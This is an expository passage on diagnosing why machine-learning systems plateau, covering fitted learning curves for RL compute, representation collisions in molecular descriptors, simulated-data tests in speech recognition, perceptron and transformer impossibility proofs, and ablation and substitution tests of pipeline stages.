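R(C) is the pass rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid, but if B is 1, it needs nine times C_mid. B and C_mid therefore describe how quickly the model improves, and only A limits its final score.

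The table gives the fitted values for four versions of the researchers' final recipe. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how much of its eventual gain each version has made by 4,000 GPU-hours, about the budget of the study's early experiments.

| Version | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Share of gain by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 70% |
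| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 12% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 15% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 48% |

Longer answers and larger batches both slow learning at first but let the model finish higher. A team that compared the standard and long-answer versions at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard one, unaware that it has the lower ceiling. With small batches, the model's scores on outside benchmarks also stagnated while its validation score was still rising.

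Most of the other choices mainly changed the speed. They included how to average the training loss over answers, how to rescale the rewards, which problems to repeat and whether to penalise long answers. Khatri and colleagues tested this in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, undoing one choice at a time from the final recipe. All the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Earlier in the study, some of the same choices had seemed to raise the ceiling of a weaker recipe. So whether a choice affects the ceiling or only the speed may depend on the rest of the recipe.

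The largest single gain in the early experiments came from higher numerical precision. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. Training uses the ratio of these probabilities, so the mismatches distort the updates. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

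A team with the faulty recipe could have fitted a good curve, found a ceiling of 0.52 and blamed the model or the whole method. The fit would have been accurate for the pipeline, including its rounding errors. A fitted ceiling can therefore be the result of an engineering fault, and the curve alone can't show whether it is. Fixing the fault made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the final recipe was in place, but it still helped the larger model. In one popular training method, the ceiling also depended on an ordinary setting, the limit on how far a single update can increase a word's probability. As that limit was raised, the ceiling rose and then fell.

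The choice of formula mattered as much as it did in the worked example. Khatri and colleagues trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours changed that prediction to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases. The sigmoid had an advantage because the fitting program searched only for sigmoid ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out 1.0. But 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limits on the search did not produce it.

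### When the data cannot identify a ceiling

Few teams can train for 100,000 GPU-hours. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, argue that the sigmoid's plateau typically appears only at a late stage, far beyond the budgets of most teams with limited compute. They compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, which has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + k · ln(C/C_ref)

C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score, and every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the fit for one of their models adds about 3.9 points per doubling. The model had reached 33%, so at that rate it would reach 100% after about 17 more doublings. The law must fail by then, but it could still be accurate for the next doubling or two, which may be all a team can afford.

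The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-14B in two runs, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the fitted range the laws were almost indistinguishable, with R² values that never differed by more than 0.04 across five benchmarks and both runs. During the extra training, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run with code levelled off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores.

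The algebra of the sigmoid explains why the early data could not tell these outcomes apart. Near its midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately a straight line in ln C:

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)/2 + (B(A − R₀)/4) · ln(C/C_mid)

A straight line gives only two numbers, a slope and a height, but the sigmoid has three unknowns even when R₀ is known. A sigmoid that climbs steeply to a low ceiling can therefore produce the same line as one that climbs gently to a high ceiling. Only the bend distinguishes them, so a team that stops before reaching it can't tell which curve it is on.

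The study's fitted ceilings show how imprecise these estimates can be. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same scores from the run with code twice, and got a ceiling of 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps. For the mathematics run on that benchmark, the fit to GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, the highest value allowed, and the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues describe the midpoint in the fit to training steps as weakly identified. A team that gets an estimate like this should report that it has not found a ceiling.

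The two studies are compatible. The learning curve bends if a run is long enough, as in the 100,000 GPU-hour run, but many shorter runs end while the log-linear law still holds. A team with one of these shorter runs can forecast the gain from its next doubling of compute, but it has no basis for concluding that its approach has reached a ceiling.

### Curves that worsen, break or cross

All the formulas so far assume that more resources never make performance worse. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which a model's performance, averaged over training samples, gets worse as the training set grows.

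In peaking, also called double descent, the error rises to a peak and then falls. For some linear classifiers, the peak occurs when the number of examples roughly equals the number of input features, where the fitted weights are most unstable. A team that sees its error rise near this point should try stronger regularisation or a much larger training set before it blames the representation.

In dipping, the error eventually rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. This requires that the model family not contain the best answer and that training optimise something other than the score the team reports, as when a classifier minimises squared error but the team counts mistakes. More data then takes the model closer to the best solution for the wrong objective. For example, when researchers trained a decision-tree program on the parity task with every input relevant, its test error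 rose as they added examples. Loog and Viering relate this to the program's greedy method, which picks each split for its immediate benefit, although no single input predicts the label.

Error can also rise when neither explanation applies. Suppose a learner estimates the chance that a fair coin lands heads, and starts by treating all values as equally likely. Before any flip it predicts 1/2, which happens to be exactly right, and its expected loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The first flip can only move it away from that answer. It then predicts either 1/3 or 2/3, and its expected loss on the next flip rises to 0.752. With more flips, the loss falls back toward 0.693.

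It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Mohr and van Rijn report that most measured curves over training-set size are well behaved, and an early database of 246 datasets and 20 classifiers showed little peaking. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a successor with more closely spaced measurements, found more ill-behaved curves than earlier work. At least one of them improved when the researchers rescaled the input features, so an ill-behaved curve is another reason to check the pipeline.

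A curve can also change slope while it keeps improving. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) models such curves as several power laws joined at smooth or sharp breaks. It finds that a few breaks are often enough and that the fits extrapolate quite accurately. But with enough segments the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will extrapolate, and the team again has to test it on larger runs. If a break lies well beyond the largest run, the measured points may not show it.

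Two well-behaved curves can also cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression was better on small training sets and the trees on large ones. A team whose simple model has stalled may therefore have rejected a better one earlier because it was trained on too little data.

### How far to trust a forecast

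The best-tested forecasts extend only a short way beyond the fitted data. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted the first half of a run and predicted the second half, and their longest forecast went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. Cheng and colleagues checked theirs at a factor of nearly two and found them reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Extrapolations of object-detection accuracy to 10¹² images, or of adversarial robustness to 10³⁰ operations, have no comparable check. They may still show that a goal would take an impractical amount of data or compute, but the exact figures mean little.

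Even short-range forecasts fail for several practical reasons. The early part of a run may follow a different pattern from the rest, so Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. Training can also become unstable. In their standard setup, this usually happened once 10% to 15% of the answers hit the length limit and were cut off, and the scores then fell without recovering. A curve fitted before that point doesn't predict this drop, so a team has to track the share of cut-off answers separately.

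A floor estimate is most useful when the team compares its whole uncertainty range with the goal. If the goal is below the entire range under every formula that passes the test on larger runs, adding more of the resource being scaled will not reach it with the current pipeline. If the goal is inside the range, the team needs another measurement, preferably at a much larger size. If the goal is above the range, the team can estimate how much more of the resource it needs. The same applies to the floors that researchers have fitted to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of learned directions.

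In the worked example, the measurement at 100,000 examples put the floor between 0.075 and 0.084, so that pipeline can't reach 7% error at any dataset size. The true curve reaches 9% error at about 570,000 examples, but because the floor is uncertain, the estimate ranges from roughly 400,000 to 900,000. This is a capacity plateau for a team that can collect a million examples and a wrong-representation plateau for a team that can collect only 200,000. A team that can collect 600,000 can't tell yet which it has, and would do better to measure the error at 300,000 before committing to the rest.

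## Testing whether the representation can hold the answer

A learning curve can show that a pipeline will stop short of its goal, but not why. If the representation is the cause, a team can sometimes show this without collecting more data. It can look for inputs that the representation fails to distinguish, or run the model on artificial data that satisfy the model's assumptions. For simple enough systems, it can prove that no choice of parameters gives the right answer.

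### Two inputs with the same description

A model works from a description of an object and not from the object itself. Suppose two objects, A and B, have the same description but different correct answers, y_A and y_B. The model must then make the same prediction p for both. Let m be the midpoint of the two answers and Δ the difference between them. If A and B are equally common, the mean squared error on the pair is

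½(p − y_A)² + ½(p − y_B)² = (p − m)² + Δ²/4.

If a representation encodes two cases, A and B, identically but their correct answers differ by Δ, a model using that representation must give both the same prediction. When A and B are equally common, predicting the midpoint gives the lowest possible mean squared error, Δ²/4. If A accounts for a share q of the cases and B for the rest, the minimum is q(1 − q)Δ². More examples, more parameters and longer training can't reduce this minimum if the representation still encodes A and B identically.

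How much a collision like this matters depends on how often it occurs. If the energies of two colliding molecules differ by 4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), every model's average error on that pair is at least 2 kcal/mol. But if such pairs make up 1% of the test set, they add only about 0.02 kcal/mol to the average error over the whole set.

*Understanding molecular representations in machine learning* (Huang and von Lilienfeld, 2016) showed how a learning curve changes when there is a collision, meaning that two different inputs get the same description. The toy task was to predict a bell-shaped function of a number x from a description of x. One description was a quadratic function with its minimum at x = 2, which gives x = 1 and x = 3 the same value. The error stopped falling as the training set grew with this description, but kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes with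 descriptions that gave every x its own value. These lines had the same slope, but were lower when the description resembled the target function more closely.

A poor representation can do two kinds of harm. Collisions set a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. A representation that has no collisions but is badly matched to the target multiplies the error by a constant. More data can make up for that, though it may take much more. If the scaling exponent is 0.25, offsetting a doubled error takes 16 times as many examples.

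Different real molecules can have the same representation if a model describes them only by a list of the distances between their atoms. For example, four argon atoms at the corners of a rectangle with sides 1 and 2 are separated by distances of 1, 1, 2, 2, √5 and √5. The six distances are the same if three of the atoms are at the corners of an isosceles triangle with base 2 and height 2, and the fourth is at the midpoint of the base. A model that adds up one contribution per pair of atoms will give both clusters the same energy, however the contributions depend on distance. A term that depends on three atoms at once can distinguish them.

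Collisions can also exist without visibly slowing the fall in error as training data grows. Descriptions that use only pairs of atoms have infinitely many collisions, but when Huang and von Lilienfeld tested one on thousands of small organic molecules, its error fell about as fast as that of descriptions with angles added, though it was higher throughout. This was probably because few of the molecules in the data came close to colliding. A description that recorded little more than the volume of each atom did show the expected pattern. For heat capacity, it beat the alternatives on very small training sets, but its error fell more slowly and ended up higher than theirs.

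### Collisions in the standard descriptions of atoms

Many models of molecules and materials describe each atom's surroundings by the triangles it forms with pairs of neighbours. Chemists widely believed that a complete list of these triangles fixes the surroundings, apart from rotations and reflections. *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues, 2020) refuted this by showing two different arrangements of four identical neighbours, on a circle around a central atom, that give the same list of triangles.

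In their example, one arrangement has neighbours at 0°, 45°, 90° and 225°, and the other has them at 0°, 45°, 135° and 180°. In both, the angles between pairs of neighbours are 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135° and 180°, so the lists of triangles are identical. But no rotation or reflection turns one arrangement into the other.

The researchers then built colliding versions of methane, which has one carbon atom and four hydrogens. On a family of these molecules, a model that used only the triangles around the carbon atom had an error of 12 kcal/mol. Adding the triangles around the hydrogens cut the error to 0.027 kcal/mol, and replacing the triangles around the carbon with tetrahedra cut it to 0.011 kcal/mol. Tetrahedra also have collisions, but not for these molecules.

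Exact collisions are rare. The positions of four neighbours have nine degrees of freedom after allowing for rotation, and the colliding arrangements form a seven-dimensional set, so a random molecule almost never lands on it. But the methane model also made large errors on molecules that were close to colliding, because a smooth model's prediction cannot easily change sharply when its input hardly changes. *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations* (2026) gives an extreme example of two seven-neighbour structures that are 2.1 ångströms apart, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond, while their descriptions differ by about 10⁻⁶.

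To test whether near-collisions matter in a large dataset, Pozdnyakov and colleagues generated about three million random methane structures, none of which collided exactly. A neural network that used triangles around all five atoms showed clear signs of levelling off. Switching to tetrahedra reduced the error by 40%, to about 0.5 kcal/mol, although the network using triangles could do better on small training sets. The gain is modest in practice, because chemists often consider an error of 1 kcal/mol small enough and both networks were below that.

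Their method for finding near-collisions would work in many other fields. A team measures the distance between each pair of examples under the current description and under a richer one, then looks for pairs that are close under the first and far apart under the second. If the correct answers for a pair differ by more than the measurement noise, the current description leaves out information needed for the task. The team should check the labels of these pairs first, because a wrong label can look just like a collision. It can also test whether people can answer correctly from the machine's description alone, as some object-detection researchers have done.

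Including larger clusters of atoms removes some collisions but not all. *Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (2023) notes that for any fixed cluster size, some pairs of different structures remain indistinguishable to any model. In *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors*, Domina and Ceriotti (2026) describe a pair that agree on every cluster of up to seven neighbours. They found examples with the help of language models, which linked the problem to music theorists' work on different sets of notes that contain the same smaller chords equally often.

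Each structure in that pair has 9,912 neighbours around a single atom, and Domina and Ceriotti acknowledge that their high-order examples look nothing like plausible chemistry. They also say that, outside cases like methane, it is hard to tell whether a model's poor accuracy comes from incomplete descriptions or some other design choice. A collision proves that a description has a limit, but to blame a plateau on that limit, a team also has to show that collisions or near-collisions are common enough in its own data to cause the plateau.

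### Data that obey the model's assumptions

A representation can also fail because it includes a false assumption about how the data arise. Most models include several false assumptions, many of them harmless, so a team needs to know which ones reduce accuracy. The team can find out by generating data that satisfies every assumption, then introducing the properties of real data one at a time.

Speech recognition is the clearest example. For decades, most recognisers used hidden Markov models. These systems convert sound into a short list of numbers, called a frame, every ten milliseconds. They treat each speech sound as a sequence of a few states, each of which produces frames from its own probability distribution. They also assume that successive frames from a state are independent draws. Engineers always knew this was false, because a voice changes little in ten milliseconds, but they didn't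 know how much the error mattered.

In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) trained a small recogniser on 66 hours of newspaper text read aloud. They then generated artificial test utterances from the trained model and made them more realistic in stages. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

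| Test data | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Frames and timing both generated by the model | 0.2% |
| The same, with correlated numbers within each frame | 0.3% |
| The same as the first row, with more extreme values | 0.4% |
| Real frames, drawn at random for each state | 0.5% |
| The same, with the timing of the real utterances | 0.6% |
| The same, but with the original first frame of each state | 5.7% |
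| Real utterances | 17.7% |

The first five rows rule out several possible causes of the errors. The model assumed bell-shaped distributions, and real frames departed from them badly, but recognition remained almost perfect when the frames were real and independent. Large errors appeared only when the original order of the frames was restored. A stretch of speech within one state lasted 3.4 frames on average, so restoring the first frame of each stretch changed fewer than a third of the frames. The error rate still rose from 0.6% to 5.7%.

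Dependence between frames distorts the recogniser's scores because it treats repeated evidence as new. Within a state, the scores of neighbouring frames typically had a correlation of about 0.8. If three measurements all have that correlation with one another, averaging them gives only as much precision as averaging about 1.15 independent measurements, but the recogniser treats them as three. Wegmann and Gillick suggest that a long vowel can therefore outweigh a short consonant.

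This does not mean that a better model could reach 0.6% on real speech. Independent frames contain more information than the repetitive frames of a real recording, and the random draws mixed frames from different speakers. Some of the gap between 0.6% and 17.7% comes from how the model uses the evidence, which a better model could fix. The rest comes from the artificial speech being easier, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The 17.7% figure was not a hard floor for this kind of model, since a different training method lowered it to 12% without changing the independence assumption.

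The experiment can also mislead if the system keeps a correction designed for real data. Wegmann and Gillick first measured a 2.0% error rate on fully simulated speech, instead of 0.2%, because their recogniser still gave extra weight to how likely each word sequence was. This standard adjustment compensates for dependence between frames. Simulated frames are independent, so the adjustment increased errors until the researchers removed it. A team running this kind of test has to check its own system for similar corrections.

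Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011), in *Don't multiply lightly*, applied the method more systematically, replacing one simulated component at a time with its real counterpart. They again found that the independence assumptions did far more damage than the model's other departures from real data. Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues, in *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR*, used the method on recordings of meetings. They built test speech from progressively longer pieces of real speech, which preserved dependence within each piece but not between pieces. They trained the recogniser on speech from either close or distant microphones. The last column shows the results of training on close microphones and testing on distant ones.

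| Test speech | Close microphones | Distant microphones | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.4% | 1.8% | 43.0% |
| Random single frames | 1.9% | 3.4% | 59.9% |
| Random whole states | 9.6% | 23.2% | 75.8% |
| Random whole speech sounds | 21.4% | 45.5% | 80.6% |
| Random whole words | 37.6% | 63.5% | 80.6% |
| Original recordings | 44.7% | 71.4% | 84.7% |

With matching microphones, the recogniser handled simulated speech almost perfectly, so the input features could separate the sounds. Parthasarathi and colleagues emphasise the step from single frames to whole states, where errors on close microphones rise fivefold. But that step adds 7.7 percentage points, while the step from speech sounds to words adds 16.2, the largest increase. A model that fixed only the dependence within states would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

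The fault in the mismatched column is different, because the features themselves change with the distance to the microphone. The error there is 43% even when every independence assumption holds, so dependence cannot be the cause. Adjusting the model's averages to the new conditions reduced the error to 15.4%, still far above 1.4%. Two recognisers with similarly poor scores on real speech could therefore need quite different repairs, and the simulated data would show which repair each one needs.

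### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

For simple systems, a proof can replace the experiment. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines that compute many yes-or-no features of a picture, multiply each by a weight, and answer yes if the total exceeds a threshold. With no restriction on the features, such a machine could answer any yes-or-no question about the picture, because one of the features could be the answer itself. So they limited how much of the picture each feature could depend on. A perceptron's order is the largest number of points that any one of its features depends on.

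Parity is the problem of determining whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. The parity theorem, as stated in *Chapter 9* of a university course, is that parity on n points requires order n, meaning that at least one feature must depend on every point in the picture.

To see why, let S(x) be the weighted total of the features for picture x and θ the threshold, and suppose that S(x) > θ exactly when x has an odd number of black points. Let c(x) be +1 for odd pictures and −1 for even ones. Then c(x)(S(x) − θ) is positive for every odd picture and never negative for an even one, so its sum over all pictures is positive. If a feature ignores some point, pair each picture with the one that differs only at that point. The feature has the same value on both pictures, while c has opposite signs, so the two contributions cancel. The threshold cancels in the same way. So if every feature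 ignores at least one point, the whole sum is zero, a contradiction. The case n = 2 is the result about XOR.

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron whose features each examine a small region cannot tell whether a figure is connected. Some long figures in two pieces become connected if only the left end or only the right end changes, but not if both do. No feature examines both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's weighted sum add up. If each change alone raises the sum above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the XOR problem again, with the two ends as inputs.

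These proofs explained a plateau that had been seen in practice. Minsky and Papert report that perceptrons usually worked on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that larger machines and longer runs usually didn't help much. They also warned that a perceptron can express some tasks that it can't learn in a practical amount of time. For some geometric patterns, the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

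But a network with another layer can compute parity without contradicting the parity theorem. For a picture with n points, it can use n hidden units, where unit j switches on when at least j points are black. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on, which gives 1 for an odd number of black points and 0 for an even number. Each hidden unit examines the whole picture, as the theorem requires, but is only a simple perceptron.

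Minsky and Papert relied on intuition about networks with more layers and had no theorem showing that such networks were useless. In *Quote Origin*, O'Toole (2026) traces the origin of their remark, an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". The fuller passage, in the university slides *Introduction to Pattern Recognition*, shows that they called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" this judgment.

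Many readers nevertheless treated the theorem and the guess as a single result. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to interpret the proofs as showing that neural networks could make no further progress. Olazaran argues that this reading became official because a rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols, was establishing itself as the legitimate form of AI, with its own funding and authority. Researchers closer to the work could interpret the same proofs quite differently.

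Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, largely agrees that readers took too much from the book, and says that it demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks. He also accepts some of the blame, acknowledging that the book misleadingly suggested single-layer machines were the heart of the field and that there was some hostility behind the research. Papert had an obvious stake in how people remembered the book, but the mathematics supports his central point.

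### Errors that fall in steps

A proof can also show how much data a representation needs. A kernel method compares a new input with every training example and sums the examples' learned weights, each multiplied by a similarity score. The similarity formula is fixed in advance, so the method can't learn which features of the input matter. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019).

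If inputs have d dimensions and the number of examples is comfortably between d^k and d^(k+1), a kernel method can fit at most a polynomial of degree k. Learning the next degree takes about d times as much data. These results assume that the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere and that the kernel's measure of similarity doesn't depend on how the sphere is rotated.

This is plausible because the number of possible terms in a polynomial grows quickly with its degree. With 100 inputs, there are 100 linear terms, 5,050 quadratic terms and 171,700 cubic terms. A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot favor the few terms that matter, so it has to estimate all the terms of a given degree together.

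Suppose the linear part of a target accounts for 50% of its variance, the quadratic part for 30% and the cubic part for 20%, and d is 100. A kernel method with 1,000 examples would leave about half the variance unexplained. With 100,000 examples it would leave about 20% unexplained, and with ten million almost none. The steps are sharp only when d is very large, so a real curve would be smoother, but each plateau could still span much of a hundredfold increase in data.

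This is a serious problem for learning-curve forecasts. A team on the first flat stretch could fit a floor of 50%, test the forecast on three times as much data, and find that it held. The floor would still be wrong, because the next drop requires even more data. If the team can't collect that much, it could try a network that learns its own features, which may need far fewer examples, as it did in the XOR task with two relevant inputs among many.

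Ghorbani and colleagues proved a similar result for two simplified kinds of neural network that stay close to their random starting point. Even with unlimited data, the number of units limits the degree of polynomial these networks can fit, and that degree rises in steps as units are added. Both kinds can approximate any reasonable function if the number of units grows without limit, but that guarantee doesn't help a team decide whether a network of practical size can fit its target function.

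Real data rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Photographs, for instance, are not spread evenly over a sphere and vary mostly along relatively few directions. The theorem is more useful for showing that long flat stretches can end than for predicting when a particular one will.

### Fixed depth and written steps

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are limited by their depth. Each pass sends the input through a fixed number of layers, so the number of consecutive steps does not grow with the length of the input. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose internal numbers have a precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. They proved that a fixed number of layers of threshold units, which are essentially small perceptrons, can reproduce everything such a transformer computes in one pass. The number of units needed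 grows only polynomially with input length.

Two layers of threshold units can still compute parity. A harder task is to follow five cups through a long series of swaps and report where each one ends up. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no such stack with a fixed number of threshold layers can do this for series of every length, so a transformer of this kind can't either, and making the layers wider would not help.

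Writing down intermediate steps removes the obstacle. A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If the model writes the order of the cups after every swap, each pass only has to apply one more swap to the latest order. The number of consecutive steps then grows with the length of the problem, although the network is the same. Parity becomes easier too, because the model can keep a running answer and XOR it with one new bit at a time.

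In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a slightly modified architecture can do every yes-or-no task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in a single reading of the input, as long as the transformer can write out a number of steps proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with that length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

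These results describe what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length. A large enough transformer can handle any single fixed length, so the theorem does not explain why a transformer fails on a series of 50 swaps. The team would have to check the training first, and then try adding layers or having the model write out intermediate steps.

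### Why a proof binds only the system it describes

In each of these cases, a modest change to the system broke one of the proof's assumptions and removed the limit.

| Limit | What the proof assumes | A change that escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons cannot compute parity | Every feature ignores part of the input | A hidden layer whose units examine all of it |
| Triangle lists confuse some molecules | The list describes one atom's surroundings | Adding the triangles around other atoms |
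| Kernel methods need about d^k examples for degree k | The measure of similarity is fixed and treats all directions alike | Learning the features |
| Transformers cannot follow arbitrarily many swaps | One pass through a fixed number of layers | Writing down intermediate steps |

As before, whether an impossibility proof rules out an approach depends on what counts as the approach. A researcher in 1969 could have said that the parity theorem refuted neural networks or that it showed they needed another layer. A team that meets such a proof should list the proof's assumptions and check each one against the system it runs and any versions it could easily switch to.

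The team should also check whether the proof rules out every answer that would be good enough, or only an exact one. Proofs about exact answers often leave room for an adequate approximation. For example, a description with collisions may be good enough if the collisions are rare.

One genuine collision shows that a description is incomplete, but a search that finds none shows only that the examples in the dataset don't collide. Even a description with no collisions may need too much data to be useful. If error is low on simulated data but high on real data, at least one of the simulation's assumptions matters, and restoring real properties in stages narrows down which. The change in error at each stage can depend on the order in which the team restores the properties, so it is only a rough guide to how much fixing that assumption would help. To measure that, the team has to change that part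 of the real system and run it again.

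## Using ablations and substitutions to find the limiting part

To find the part that limits a system, a team can make each part worse or better and see how the score changes. An ablation removes or disables a part, and the drop in the score shows how much the part contributes now. A substitution test replaces the part with a perfect or much better version, and the rise in the score shows how much improving it could help. The two tests can give very different results for the same part. A face-recognition system would fail without its face detector, but if the detector already finds 99.9% of faces, a perfect one would hardly improve the system.

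In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng illustrates ablation with an invented spam filter. Six groups of extra features raise its accuracy from 94% to 99.9%. When the team removes the groups one after another, the largest drop, from 98.9% to 95%, comes from removing the features that describe the email's text. The team learns which of the added features helped, but not how to eliminate the remaining 0.1% error rate.

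### A three-stage pipeline

Suppose a program reads handwritten forms. The first stage finds each answer on the page, the second recognises its characters, and the third matches the result to a list of valid answers. The program gets 72% of the answers right. The team writes out the correct output of the first stage by hand, feeds it to the other two stages and measures the accuracy again. It then does the same for the second stage and then the third, keeping the earlier corrections in place.

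| Stages made perfect | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | |
| First | 74% | 2 points |
| First and second | 91% | 17 points |
| All three | 100% | 9 points |

The second stage is the better one to work on because it accounts for 17 of the 28 missing points, while months of work on the first stage could add only about two points.

A simple model shows how much this depends on the order of the substitutions. Suppose the program gets an answer right only if every stage succeeds, and the stages fail independently. The third stage then succeeds 91% of the time, the second 0.74/0.91 = 81.3%, and the first 0.72/0.74 = 97.3%. Perfecting only the second stage would raise accuracy to 0.973 × 0.91 = 88.5%, while perfecting only the third would raise it to 79.1%. Halving the second stage's errors would raise it to 80.3%, slightly more than perfecting the third stage.

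Real stages are seldom independent. For example, the list of valid answers may correct a misread character, so the team should also substitute perfect output for each stage on its own. A later stage that learned from flawed inputs may handle perfect ones badly, and the team may have to retrain it before the test is informative. The 17 points are only the gain from a perfect second stage. They don't measure how hard that stage is to improve, so the team still needs a learning curve for it.

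Some substitutions take almost no work. A speech recogniser may score possible transcripts and search for the one with the highest score. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a recogniser that is given "I love machine learning" and outputs "I love robots". The team scores the correct sentence as well. If the correct sentence scores higher than the output, the search missed it. Otherwise, the scoring is at fault. If scoring causes 95% of the errors, a perfect search would fix only about 5% of them.

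The same check works when a program learns to fly a helicopter by maximising a reward but flies worse than a human pilot. The team computes the reward for the pilot's flight. If the pilot's reward is higher than the program's, the learning algorithm has failed to find a good flight. If it isn't, the reward is wrong, and a better algorithm would only maximise the wrong reward more effectively.

### People in place of parts

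A team often has no perfect version of a part to substitute, but people may be able to do its job. Parikh and Zitnick (2010), in *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, used this idea to study why people recognised objects and scenes so much better than the software of the time. They gave people the same learning problem as the machines. Software turned each photograph into a list of numbers describing, for example, its colours or edges, and the participants saw only those numbers, displayed as a grid of coloured squares. The participants studied labelled grids and then sorted new ones into categories.

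Even the most accurate quarter of participants did worse than the best of ten standard classifiers, and their accuracy levelled off after four to sixteen examples per category. Yet people who saw the original photographs did far better than the machines on the harder datasets. Parikh and Zitnick concluded that the human advantage came mainly from better features. In the machine experiments, too, the choice of features usually affected accuracy more than the algorithm or the amount of data did. The exception was a set of indoor scenes, on which the machines did badly with every combination of features, algorithm and amount of data.

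The result is suggestive, but people don't normally learn from coloured grids. In a pilot task, their accuracy ranged from 34% to 50% depending only on the display, so the study may underestimate human learning. People looking at photographs can also use their knowledge of the world. The machines had at most 100 training images per category, so the study can't show how features would compare with data in a much larger experiment.

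*Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2011) applied the method to the stages of a single person detector. The detector computed edge features, found body parts, checked their arrangement and removed duplicate detections. On 100 photographs from PASCAL, a standard object-detection dataset, its average precision was 0.46. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more people with fewer false alarms.

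People replaced the part detector by labelling small patches as a head, torso, leg and so on, without seeing the rest of the photograph. This raised average precision by as much as 0.24. When people removed the duplicates and used the context of the whole image, precision rose by up to 0.15. When they judged the arrangement of the parts, it made no consistent difference. The study therefore clearly recommended working on part detection. The finding about arrangement is weaker because, as Parikh and Zitnick note, a spatial model could matter more when the part detections are poor.

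Their workshop paper, *Human-Debugging of Machines*, proposes the same approach for speech recognition and translation. The main difficulty is ensuring that people have no more information than the machine. This is easier for speech than for vision, because a team can recruit people who don't know the language but can't find people with no experience of seeing. Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues (2013) used human substitutes to measure the "head room" in each component of a system that divides images into labelled regions.

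### Why one scale is not enough

A part's effect can depend on the amount of data or compute. Suppose a team tests two changes to a method whose error above the floor is 2n^(−0.25), where n is the number of training examples. One change halves the error at every size, giving n^(−0.25). The other starts worse but has a larger scaling exponent, giving 4n^(−0.35).

| Examples | Original method | Constant-factor change | Larger exponent |
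|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.798 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.159 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

A test at 100 examples would reject the change that eventually performs better. At 10,000 examples both changes help, but a team that tested only at that size would pick the wrong one for a project that will grow to 100 million examples. The team needs tests at three or more well-spaced sizes to tell a lower line from a steeper one on logarithmic axes.

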